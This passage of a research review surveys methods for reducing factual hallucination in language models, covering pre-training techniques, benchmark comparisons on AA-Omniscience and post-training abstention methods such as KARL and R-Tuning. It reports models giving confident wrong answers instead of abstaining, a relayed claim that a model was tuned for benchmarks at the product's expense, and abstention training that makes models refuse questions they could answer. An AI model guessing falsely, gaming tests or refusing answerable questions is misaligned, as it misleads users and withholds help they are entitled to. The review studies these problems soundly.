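On SimpleWikiQA, a model trained with Active Reading matched the same base model given the relevant page. That baseline is weak, because the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 90.6% of the questions when given the pages.

The gain did not automatically extend to a larger body of facts. The SimpleWikiQA pages make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and when Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other pages to the training set, the score fell substantially. They largely reversed the fall by using a much higher learning rate (bigger adjustments to the weights at each step) and mixing in a large share of ordinary pre-training text. They don't know why the ordinary text helped. One of the weaker intermediate models had learned only part of what was on a page. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it named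 Geoffrey Hinton, whom the page lists as the winner for a different year.

Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles. They trained the resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, on 8 trillion tokens, half of them study material and half ordinary text. Its accuracy on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters. Accuracy rose less on two tests of better-known facts, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA.

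A rough calculation suggests that the effect was much weaker in the larger experiment than the smaller one would have led us to expect. If all of WikiExpert's correct SimpleQA answers were to questions with a Wikipedia source, it answered about 29% of those questions correctly, compared with 66% for the model that studied only the relevant pages.

WikiExpert's training covered all of Wikipedia, so its scores are little evidence of its accuracy on facts from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues also compared it with the original Llama 8B rather than with a copy trained on 8 trillion tokens of other text, so they can't separate the effect of the study material from that of extra training. The controls in the smaller experiment do separate these effects.

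All these tests use question answering, though FinanceBench also includes calculation and reasoning. On the full benchmark, the trained model scored 26.8%, while the untrained model scored 44.4% when given the document. The gain was thus weaker when the model had to do more with a fact than repeat it. The main experiments include neither long-form writing nor a later round of assistant training.

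### Preference training on a base model

The methods so far change the training text, whereas Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, changed the training objective. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If statements that brand A's shoes are red outnumber statements that brand B's are blue by a thousand to one, a model may learn to say "red" about any shoe. More text about brand B may not correct this, so their method also lowers the probability of the wrong answer.

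The researchers sample a model's likely answers to many questions of one kind and collect the most frequent ones. For each question, they pair the correct answer with some of these as wrong answers. They then use direct preference optimisation, normally a post-training technique, to make the correct answer more probable relative to the wrong one. A second term in the objective trains the model to predict the correct answer in the ordinary way. Without this term, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, fell below its starting point.

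With both terms, PretrainRL raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 13.1% to 37.7%, while ordinary continued training on the same facts raised it to 30.0%. PretrainRL raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 19.4% to 63.4%. It also raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 23.7% to 50.2%, but ordinary training lowered it to 13.4%. On a second set of questions, drawn from Wikidata, ordinary training nearly doubled Llama3-8B's accuracy. Because its results varied this much, and Liu and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, ordinary training may have been badly tuned for some of the runs. The size of PretrainRL's advantage is therefore uncertain.

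These scores also don't show that the gain extends to other facts, because Liu and colleagues tested the models on the same benchmark questions they had trained them on, with the answers included in training. For PopQA, they trained on the set three times. If the method removes a general habit of giving the popular answer, it should also help with questions left out of training. They could have tested this by holding back half of each set, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their invented people, but they report no such test.

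Liu and colleagues cite the question of what Yungay is the capital of as evidence that models already hold the rare facts. The right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the model's 50 candidates, with a probability of about 6 in 10³³. This is weak evidence, because an answer that repeats a word from the question could reach such a list even if the model hadn't stored the fact.

The tests in other formats measure side effects, not whether the model makes fewer false statements. Qwen3-4B's scores changed little on MMLU, a broad exam, and rose slightly on a set of mathematics problems. They fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, although Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline overall.

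They also claim that knowledge is more rigid after post-training, which is why they intervene earlier. Their results support this only weakly. On PopQA, the method added 24.6 points to the base version of Qwen3-4B and 22.5 to the post-trained version, and the difference between the two gains was similar on the Wikidata questions. They didn't test the more practical sequence of improving the base model and then turning it into an assistant.

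### Keeping facts outside the weights

A different approach is to keep specific facts out of the model's weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models to consult a database as they write. They later renamed the design "limited memory" language models. In their example, the training text contains a lookup request for Napoleon's date of birth just before the date. The model is trained to write the request but not to predict the date, so training does not reward memorising it. In use, the model writes a request and a program inserts the value from the database.

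To prepare the data, GPT-4o marked up 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on those documents marked up the rest. The markup produced a database of 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The control models were the same size and were trained on the same text without lookups.

At the largest size, 382 million parameters, the lookup model scored 31.9% on FactScore, compared with 14.0% for the control. FactScore breaks a generated biography into single claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports. The lookup model made about 34 claims per biography and the control about 32, so the higher score did not come from writing less. Supported claims per biography roughly doubled, from 5 to 11, but about 23 were still unsupported. On T-REx, where the model completes a short statement such as a person's profession, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 58.1%. A stricter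 version that counts only the first predicted token showed no real change.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written request with a vector (a list of numbers taken from the model's activations), which carries more of the context. The store can also hold any short span of text, not just facts in a fixed form. The table gives results for models with 360 million parameters. The store came from the same Wikipedia text that the control trained on, so it contained nothing the control had not seen.

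| Test | Control | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

The method helped on both short questions and long biographies, a wider range of formats than the other experiments tested, but barely helped on statement completion. Switching the store off removed the benefit on short questions and left the model far worse than the control on T-REx. The improvement therefore depends on both the weights and the scaffolding, and deploying the model without its store would give a less reliable product than not using the method at all.

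On biographies, however, the model still beat the control with its store off. A model that was not trained to predict specific facts may write vaguer biographies, which would raise the share of supported claims without adding knowledge. The score alone is not enough to tell whether this happened. The earlier lookup model had no such advantage.

A version of Co-LMLM trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, which Feldman and colleagues note is level with GPT-4o-mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that benchmark is meant to measure the knowledge stored in a model's weights, so the result compares a small model that can look up facts with large models answering from memory.

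The store also lets an operator cover new facts without retraining the model, by marking up new documents and adding them. Feldman and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a model predicted 895 web documents that it had not trained on. Adding entries from web text to the Wikipedia store improved these predictions substantially, and the much larger store did almost no harm on simple encyclopedia articles. The benefit thus seems to extend to whatever material the store covers. Their factual tests mostly concern the kind of facts Wikipedia records, so it is unclear how well the method works in fields such as law or medicine.

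The model can still answer wrongly when the fact is in the store. Most of the web-trained model's PopQA errors came from fetching the wrong entry, and some from not looking anything up. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Zhao and colleagues compared the lookup model with ordinary retrieval, which puts documents in the prompt of a model that has not been trained for it. Ordinary retrieval did worse on biographies but much better on T-REx.

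Feldman and colleagues leave adaptation after pre-training to future work. Their store is indexed by the model's own activations, which post-training changes, so the post-trained model's requests may no longer match the entries that the base model created. A developer could rebuild the index after each round of training, but nobody has shown whether that would restore the gain.

### Small models, artificial facts and cost

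Invented biographies let researchers rule out leaked test questions and lucky inferences because nearly every fact is independent of the others. But this independence also removes the patterns that might help a model trained on real text generalise. These experiments can show how a model learns to retrieve facts, as the celebrity result does, but not how much extra text about real chemistry or history improves guesses about related facts.

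Experiments on small models may also overstate the value of an external store, because small models can hold few facts in their parameters. Feldman and colleagues include scores for SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model with almost five times as many parameters as their largest model and far more training text. It scored higher than their web-trained model on TriviaQA (45.1% against 36.9%) but less than half as high on PopQA (24.0% against 50.6%). A larger model with more data may therefore need the store less for widely known facts. The store's advantage on obscure facts seems more likely to last as models and training data grow, but a comparison between models with different training data can't establish that.

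The obvious remedy is to repeat the experiments at full size, but that would take a prohibitive amount of computation. Zhao and colleagues trained each of their larger models in the equivalent of at most eight days on one Nvidia H100 chip. WikiExpert has about 20 times as many parameters and trained on about 300 times as many tokens. If computation grows in proportion to both, its training took roughly 6,000 times as much, or more than 130 years on a single chip at the same efficiency. Training a matched control as well would double that, and current commercial models are much larger than WikiExpert.

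Testing whether a gain persists after post-training takes much less compute once the base models exist. Meta has released both WikiExpert and the Llama 3.1 8B model it was built from. Another laboratory could give both the same assistant training and compare their errors on questions, biographies and summaries. The comparison would show whether the extra accuracy persists in the finished assistant, although the cause of any difference would remain uncertain because the control is still missing.

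## Comparisons between released models

Researchers can avoid the cost of pre-training experiments by comparing released models, whose developers have already paid for the training. They can put the same questions to dozens of models, some far larger than any in the experiments above, and look for patterns in the errors. But they can't control how the models differ. If the larger of two models makes fewer mistakes, the reason may be its size, its training text or its post-training.

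### Model size and topic frequency

The theory of rare facts explained invented references less well than any other kind of hallucination. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service called SourceVerify compared the titles, authors, years, venues and identifiers of the models' 8,913 references with real records. Each reference received a quality score from 0 to 1, which fell if details were wrong or the work was off topic.

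Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers checked its reliability. The tool's ratings matched those of human reviewers in 94.4% of cases, and all its mistakes were failures to confirm real papers.

The researchers then fitted a curve to the scores of 16 open models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. All 16 models are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. Putting two model sizes and two topics into the formula gives these predictions:

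| Predicted quality | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Size has the stronger effect. Ten times as many parameters raise the prediction as much as a literature about 1,600 times as large.

Model size explains 42% of the variation in quality across models and topics, and topic explains a further 18%, for a total of 60%. Smith and colleagues contrast the 60% with figures of 74–94% within single model families, but those fits use one average score per model and as few as three models. A fit to all 16 models together, also using one average score per model, explains 79%, so sorting the models by family improves the fit less than the contrast suggests.

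The curve has three regimes, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. On the floor, models fill in a template. Eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. On the ramp, quality climbs steadily with size and topic frequency, and models often name a real paper but get some of its details wrong. Near the ceiling, further increases add little. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85, so the ceiling may be higher than the commercial models' scores suggest.

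How much a larger model helps depends on the topic and the starting size. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters raises the predicted score by 0.55 for climate change and 0.31 for rural school dropout. Going from 405 billion to 1.6 trillion raises it by 0.10 for climate change and 0.22 for rural school dropout. Testing the second step only on popular topics would therefore underestimate how much it helps on less popular ones.

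The formula may overestimate scores on rare topics. On rural school dropout, it predicts 0.56 for a model of DeepSeek V4 Pro's size, but the model scored 0.43. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on that topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 20 times the size of the largest model they tested. They recommend retrieval for topics this rare.

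A separate measurement supports the idea that larger models can recall more obscure material. The median reference that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

These results are correlations for one kind of fact, and Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data. Models with the same number of parameters but different training differed in quality by up to 0.23, which neither variable can explain. The prompt also required ten references and allowed no commentary, so models had little chance to abstain. The experiment therefore measures how well models recall references when required to answer, and provides almost no evidence about when they would otherwise abstain.

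### Accuracy follows size, guessing does not

AA-Omniscience lets models admit ignorance instead of answering, and the prompt tells them that this is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues used a GPT-5 agent to write the 6,000 questions on 42 topics from authoritative sources, and removed questions that were too easy for leading models. The models tested have no search or other tools.

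Besides accuracy and the conditional hallucination rate, the test includes a net score, the Omniscience Index. The index is the percentage of all questions answered correctly (accuracy) minus the percentage answered wrongly, so any two of these three numbers give the third.

Among open models, whose size is public, accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but the conditional hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Jackson and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because Llama guessed less. Llama's conditional hallucination rate was 51%.

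The commercial models varied just as much. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a conditional rate of 26%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered more questions correctly (39%), but its conditional rate was 81%, so it also got more than twice as many wrong, about 49%.

The most extreme case is MiniCPM5-1B. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed its conditional rate as 1%, the lowest of any model. To score that low, it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, and a model that small can hold few of the facts tested, so it rarely gives wrong answers but is probably not very useful.

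One would expect this pattern if pre-training largely determines what a model knows and post-training largely determines whether it guesses. That explanation also fits the results on references, where every model had to answer and size mattered a great deal. The comparison can't confirm it, though, because the models differ in both kinds of training.

### What changed from one release to the next

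The table below shows these measures for two series of releases, using the original version of AA-Omniscience. Figures that the sources don't state directly are calculated from the definitions.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 44 |
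| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | about 90% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 50% | 22% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 15% | 7% | 44 |

BB.LV's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), the source of the GPT-5.5 figures, calls the model's 86% hallucination rate "shockingly high". That rate applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.7's rate on the same measure was 36%. Even if it had known none of the answers, it would have given wrong answers to 36% of all questions, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5.

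Although its conditional rate was slightly higher, GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it was more accurate. Astra was six points more accurate than GPT-5.5, but at GPT-5.5's conditional rate that gain would have lowered the wrong-answer share only to about 32%. The rest of the drop to 19% came from less guessing.

Google's releases show an even clearer shift. Jackson and colleagues report accuracy figures only one point apart for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, but the newer model gave about 1,100 fewer wrong answers, getting 22% of the questions wrong compared with 40% for the older one. One would expect this if the two models shared a base model and differed in post-training, but their similar accuracy doesn't prove that they did.

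Based on the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, Gemini 4 Argon and Astra both have a net score of about 44 when one point is deducted for each wrong answer. Argon has fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones, so which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. With no deduction, Astra leads by 63 to 51. With a deduction of three points, which corresponds to answering only when at least 75% confident, Argon leads by about 29 to 6.

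Small differences in the table mean little. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it grades several tests, including this one, and reported a slight increase in scores. Only the Astra and Argon figures date from after that change.

### The latest standings

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a smaller version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed saturated questions, which too many models could already answer, so most models score lower than before without having become worse. At about the start of November, three different models led on the three main measures:

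- **Net score:** Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.
- **Accuracy:** Claude Fable 5.1 with 68%.
- **Conditional hallucination rate:** Gemini 4 Argon with 4%, followed by Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%.

By these figures, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. Artificial Analysis has also reported on a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, so the ranking may have changed.

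Press reports have mixed up the two Gemini models. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it had the best net score. Argon had the lower conditional rate, at 4%. It also gave fewer wrong answers overall, since that rate limits its errors to at most 4% of all questions.

Argon's rate was 15% on the original questions and 4% on the new set, which suggests that rates from different versions of the test are not comparable. The new set removed questions that nearly every model gets right, but this should hardly affect a rate that leaves out correct answers. Something else about the test or how Argon was run probably changed as well.

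The new version provides some evidence that developers haven't inflated their scores by training on the published questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, so models trained on the published ones should do better on those. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. This check can't detect tuning to the general style of the questions, because both sets share it. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report in which two people raised a similar worry, that Google's engineers had optimised Argon for tests at the expense of the product.

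AA-Omniscience now also counts towards a widely quoted overall ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, in a way that penalises guessing. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on the test contributes 10% of the index, and a low conditional hallucination rate contributes another 5%. With these weights, a model that answers half the questions correctly and rarely guesses raises its expected score by giving an extra answer only if that answer is more than about 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues called for this kind of change, but nobody has yet shown that it makes developers train their models differently.

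### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between facts missing from a model's weights and facts the model has stored but fails to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of the facts they tested is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded such a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the model's answers to either task were correct.

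To test whether the model could recall the fact, the researchers removed the article and asked four questions. Two were direct, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model had to answer all four correctly most of the time. The researchers ran this test with and without written intermediate steps, which they call "thinking".

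GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. So most of the strongest models' errors on this test concerned facts they had apparently stored.

Gemini 3 Pro did worse on obscure facts than on popular ones, and the gap was larger in recall than in encoding. The model had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited, a gap of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones, a gap of 21 points.

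Across the four sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that the models had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%. But the share that they had encoded and could not recall grew, peaking at 40% when the models answered without thinking.

The two definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once with a helpful context, but as recalled only if the model succeeds on four separate questions with no context. The context, typically about 100 words, may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Even under the softer standard of counting only the direct questions, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

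The effect of thinking is a better argument that the encoding test measures something real. In models built to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. If the encoding test had picked up only lucky guesses, thinking should have helped both groups about equally. Calderon and colleagues also found that models had more trouble producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but recognised both equally easily in multiple-choice form.

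Allen-Zhu and Li's models also failed to answer questions about facts they could recite, until the pre-training text stated those facts in varied wording. The remedy for a recall failure may therefore lie in pre-training as well as in post-training or longer thinking, and Calderon and colleagues list study material in pre-training as one option. A recall failure does suggest that a laboratory can raise accuracy without adding facts, and that such a gain might extend to many facts at once.

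Models are most likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia, because most models train on it and its subjects are relatively prominent. AA-Omniscience's questions cover legal provisions, software versions and other specialist details, many of which frontier models may never have stored. We therefore can't assume that the 95–98% figure applies to the errors in the tables above.

### Why these comparisons do not isolate causes

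A new release usually changes the training data, model size, post-training and tools at once. As Raschka notes in *AA Intelligence Index*, a difference in scores therefore cannot show which design choice caused it. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, mainly as a scaling-up of pre-training, but the model was also post-trained before release, so comparing it with its predecessor GPT-4o measures the combined effect of both.

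Developers' own figures also depend on choices such as which prompts to use, which older model to compare against and whether to allow web search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a 55% lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Search, which tests answers that draw on web search, and a 35% lower error rate on FACTS Parametric, which tests knowledge stored in the model. Both tests belong to Google's own FACTS benchmark.

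These are relative reductions, so they don't show how many errors remain. A 35% cut could take an error rate from 80% to 52% or from 20% to 13%. The larger gain on the search test might come from better queries, better reading of the results or more background knowledge. An operator who switches search off should expect a gain closer to the smaller one.

An outside test supports Google's claim about memory. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 14 points higher for accuracy on AA-Omniscience than Grok 4, the previous leader, while its conditional hallucination rate of 88% was the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Grok 4 had answered 39% correctly, so Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 39%. The share of wrong answers therefore fell from at least 54% to about 41%. This drop came from more correct answers, because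 when the newer model didn't answer correctly, it was just as likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining. A second test by different people makes it less likely that the gain is an artefact of Google's questions, but it doesn't show whether more parameters, better data or better recall produced the gain.

Some comparisons between released models hold more factors constant. Models in one family, such as the four sizes of Gemma 3, usually share much of their data and training recipe, which makes size a more plausible explanation for their differences. Running one model with thinking on and off keeps the weights fixed, so the gains that Calderon and colleagues found in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 must come from the extra computation.

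A comparison can also hold the base model fixed and vary only the later training. Smith and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B alongside Hermes, a version that another developer had trained further. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 806 for the original and 589 for Hermes, so the further training may have helped the model recall more obscure papers. But this is one pair of models answering one prompt, and the later training could also have changed which papers the model listed. A crossed design is needed to separate such effects reliably.

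## Post-training tested on tasks it was not trained on

Other researchers have made comparisons like the one between Llama 3.1 405B and Hermes in controlled experiments. They post-train a small open model on one set of questions, then test the original and post-trained versions on sets they kept out of training. Since both versions start from the same weights, the post-training explains any difference beyond chance. In most of these experiments, researchers train the model to abstain.

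### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Post-training can also cause hallucinations. A model trained to state facts it has no basis for may learn to answer other questions without a basis too. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to it. The model learned examples with new facts much more slowly than ones that matched what it already knew, but as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

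*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations from later work. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model handles unfamiliar questions the way they were handled in its training examples. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that learning a new fact makes its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. The paper adds that most of this work covers only questions answered from memory and mixes different kinds of knowledge in training, so the effects on other tasks are less clear.

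If Kang and colleagues' explanation is right, a model trained to answer some unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" should learn to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions too.

### How abstention training works

Abstention training starts by estimating which questions the model can answer correctly. Developers ask the model each training question, often several times, and compare its answers with the correct one. R-Tuning, an early method, then fine-tunes the model on examples that express uncertainty wherever it answered incorrectly. The labels in these examples apply only to that model at the time it was tested, because a larger model may answer those questions correctly and the original model may improve during training.

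Reinforcement learning rewards answers as the model produces them, instead of training on fixed labels. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples eight answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

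The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, with this reward, and it stopped abstaining altogether. An earlier method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is threshold scoring at 50%.

This is a sensible way to score a finished model, but during training it can teach the model to abstain too often. Suppose the model answers a hard question wrongly seven times and abstains once. The average reward is −0.875, so the abstention, which scores 0, is above average and becomes more likely. Early in training, groups of responses like this far outnumber those that contain both an abstention and a correct answer. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learned to answer better. In the worst run, it ended up abstaining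 on every question, and since every reward was then 0, it stopped learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

KARL sets the reward separately for each question:

1. The model produces eight answers.
2. If at least one is correct, the question counts as answerable. Correct answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1.
3. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

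This reward alone would not avoid the trap, because it still favours abstaining in a group of wrong answers and abstentions. KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the simple reward, which gives zero to both wrong answers and abstentions, so a group without a correct answer has no effect. The other half use KARL's own reward, so that the model does not stop abstaining. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward, to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

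Gao and colleagues tested what each part contributes on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain if unsure | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| First stage only | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Only the simple reward in the first stage | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 |
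| Full method | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

When the first stage used only the simple reward, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage then had no abstentions to encourage, so the model never started abstaining again. The full method produces more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than the original model. The second stage itself lowered accuracy by about 8 points and wrong answers by about 15 points, so Gao and colleagues' claim that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy holds only in comparison with the original model.

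KARL's test of what a model knows is also lenient, because one correct answer in a group of eight attempts is enough to pass. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, 57% of groups will pass. KARL then penalises abstention on that question, even though 90% of the model's guesses would be wrong.

### From one set of questions to others

Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 Natural Questions items and tested on three other datasets. TriviaQA contains easier general-knowledge questions, BioASQ covers biomedicine, and ARC-Challenge (ARC-C) consists of multiple-choice science questions. Each cell below gives the percentage correct, then the percentage wrong, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

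| Method | Natural Questions (trained) | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 18.0 |
| Simple reward | 56.3 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 1.9 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

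The abstention learned through KARL carried over to new topics. The conditional hallucination rate fell from 90% to 29% on Natural Questions, from 95% to 27% on TriviaQA and from 99% to 22% on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. On ARC-C, which is multiple choice, it fell only from 98% to 55%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ARC-C rate fell only from 93% to 82%, and the share of wrong answers only from 11.1% to 10.5%. Switching to multiple choice seems to have weakened the effect more than switching to biomedicine, perhaps because a list of options encourages guessing.

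The other abstention methods became too cautious on questions outside their training set. TruthRL lowered Llama's accuracy by 4 points on Natural Questions but by 17 on BioASQ. R-Tuning lowered accuracy by 14 points on Natural Questions and by 71 on ARC-C, where the model declined to answer 88% of the questions. A developer who tested only on Natural Questions would have badly underestimated these losses.

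The simple reward did not teach the model to abstain, but it raised accuracy on BioASQ by 10 points. Training on Natural Questions is unlikely to have taught the model that many biomedical facts. The model probably learned to recall stored facts more reliably, or to phrase its answers in ways the grader accepts. If recall improved, Calderon and colleagues' results on stored but unrecalled facts would predict this kind of broad gain.

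An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, found the same weakness in R-Tuning with a different training set, ParaRel, which asks models to complete factual statements. R-Tuning lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 48.8% to 40.5% on ParaRel, but from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA and from 65.3% to 14.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions.

An and Xu's own method, FISCORE, samples ten answers and rewards the model for calling an answer "sure" if at least half of the samples agree with it, and "unsure" otherwise. They score each method on whether it keeps the answers the original model had right and abstains on those it had wrong. R-Tuning beat FISCORE on ParaRel, the training set, by 79.0 to 74.3, but lost on TriviaQA by 49.5 to 70.8 and on both other unseen sets. Comparing the methods only on ParaRel would have favoured the one that transferred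 worse. With FISCORE, accuracy on Natural Questions still fell from 37.1% to 21.7%.

### Learning to check an answer

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) introduce VeriFY, a method that teaches a model to check its answer before deciding whether to give it. To build a training example, they have the model answer a question from TriviaQA. A larger model then writes a second question that tests this answer, for instance by rephrasing the original. The model being trained answers the second question, then answers the original again. If its two answers to the original question agree, the example ends with an answer. Otherwise, it ends with an abstention. Wrong answers stay in the example as context, but the model isn't trained to reproduce them.

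VeriFY trains only on TriviaQA. The table shows one version of it on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time.

| Test | Answers given that were right, before | After | Known answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trained) | 77.8% | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| HotpotQA | 44.2% | 56.0% | 80.7% |
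| Natural Questions | 53.5% | 64.3% | 86.9% |
| FreshQA | 50.0% | 58.2% | 87.7% |

Reliability improved about as much on two of the unseen sets as on TriviaQA, and slightly less on FreshQA. But the model withheld 12–19% of the answers it knew on the unseen sets, compared with 6% on TriviaQA.

The figures Altinisik and colleagues report don't support their claim that VeriFY consistently hallucinates less than two alternatives on unseen sets. One alternative, knowledge probing, trains a model to refuse questions it previously got wrong. On all three unseen sets and at both model sizes tested, a larger share of the answers it gave were right than with VeriFY. Its weakness is that it refuses too often, and on HotpotQA it kept only 42% of Gemma-2-9B's known answers.

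The second alternative does not change the model's weights. It samples several answers and abstains if they disagree. VeriFY beat this check by only 0.5 to 2.1 points on Gemma-2-9B, on a score that balances reliability against how many known answers the model keeps. VeriFY's main advantage on unseen sets may therefore be that it uses less compute, since it does not need repeated sampling.

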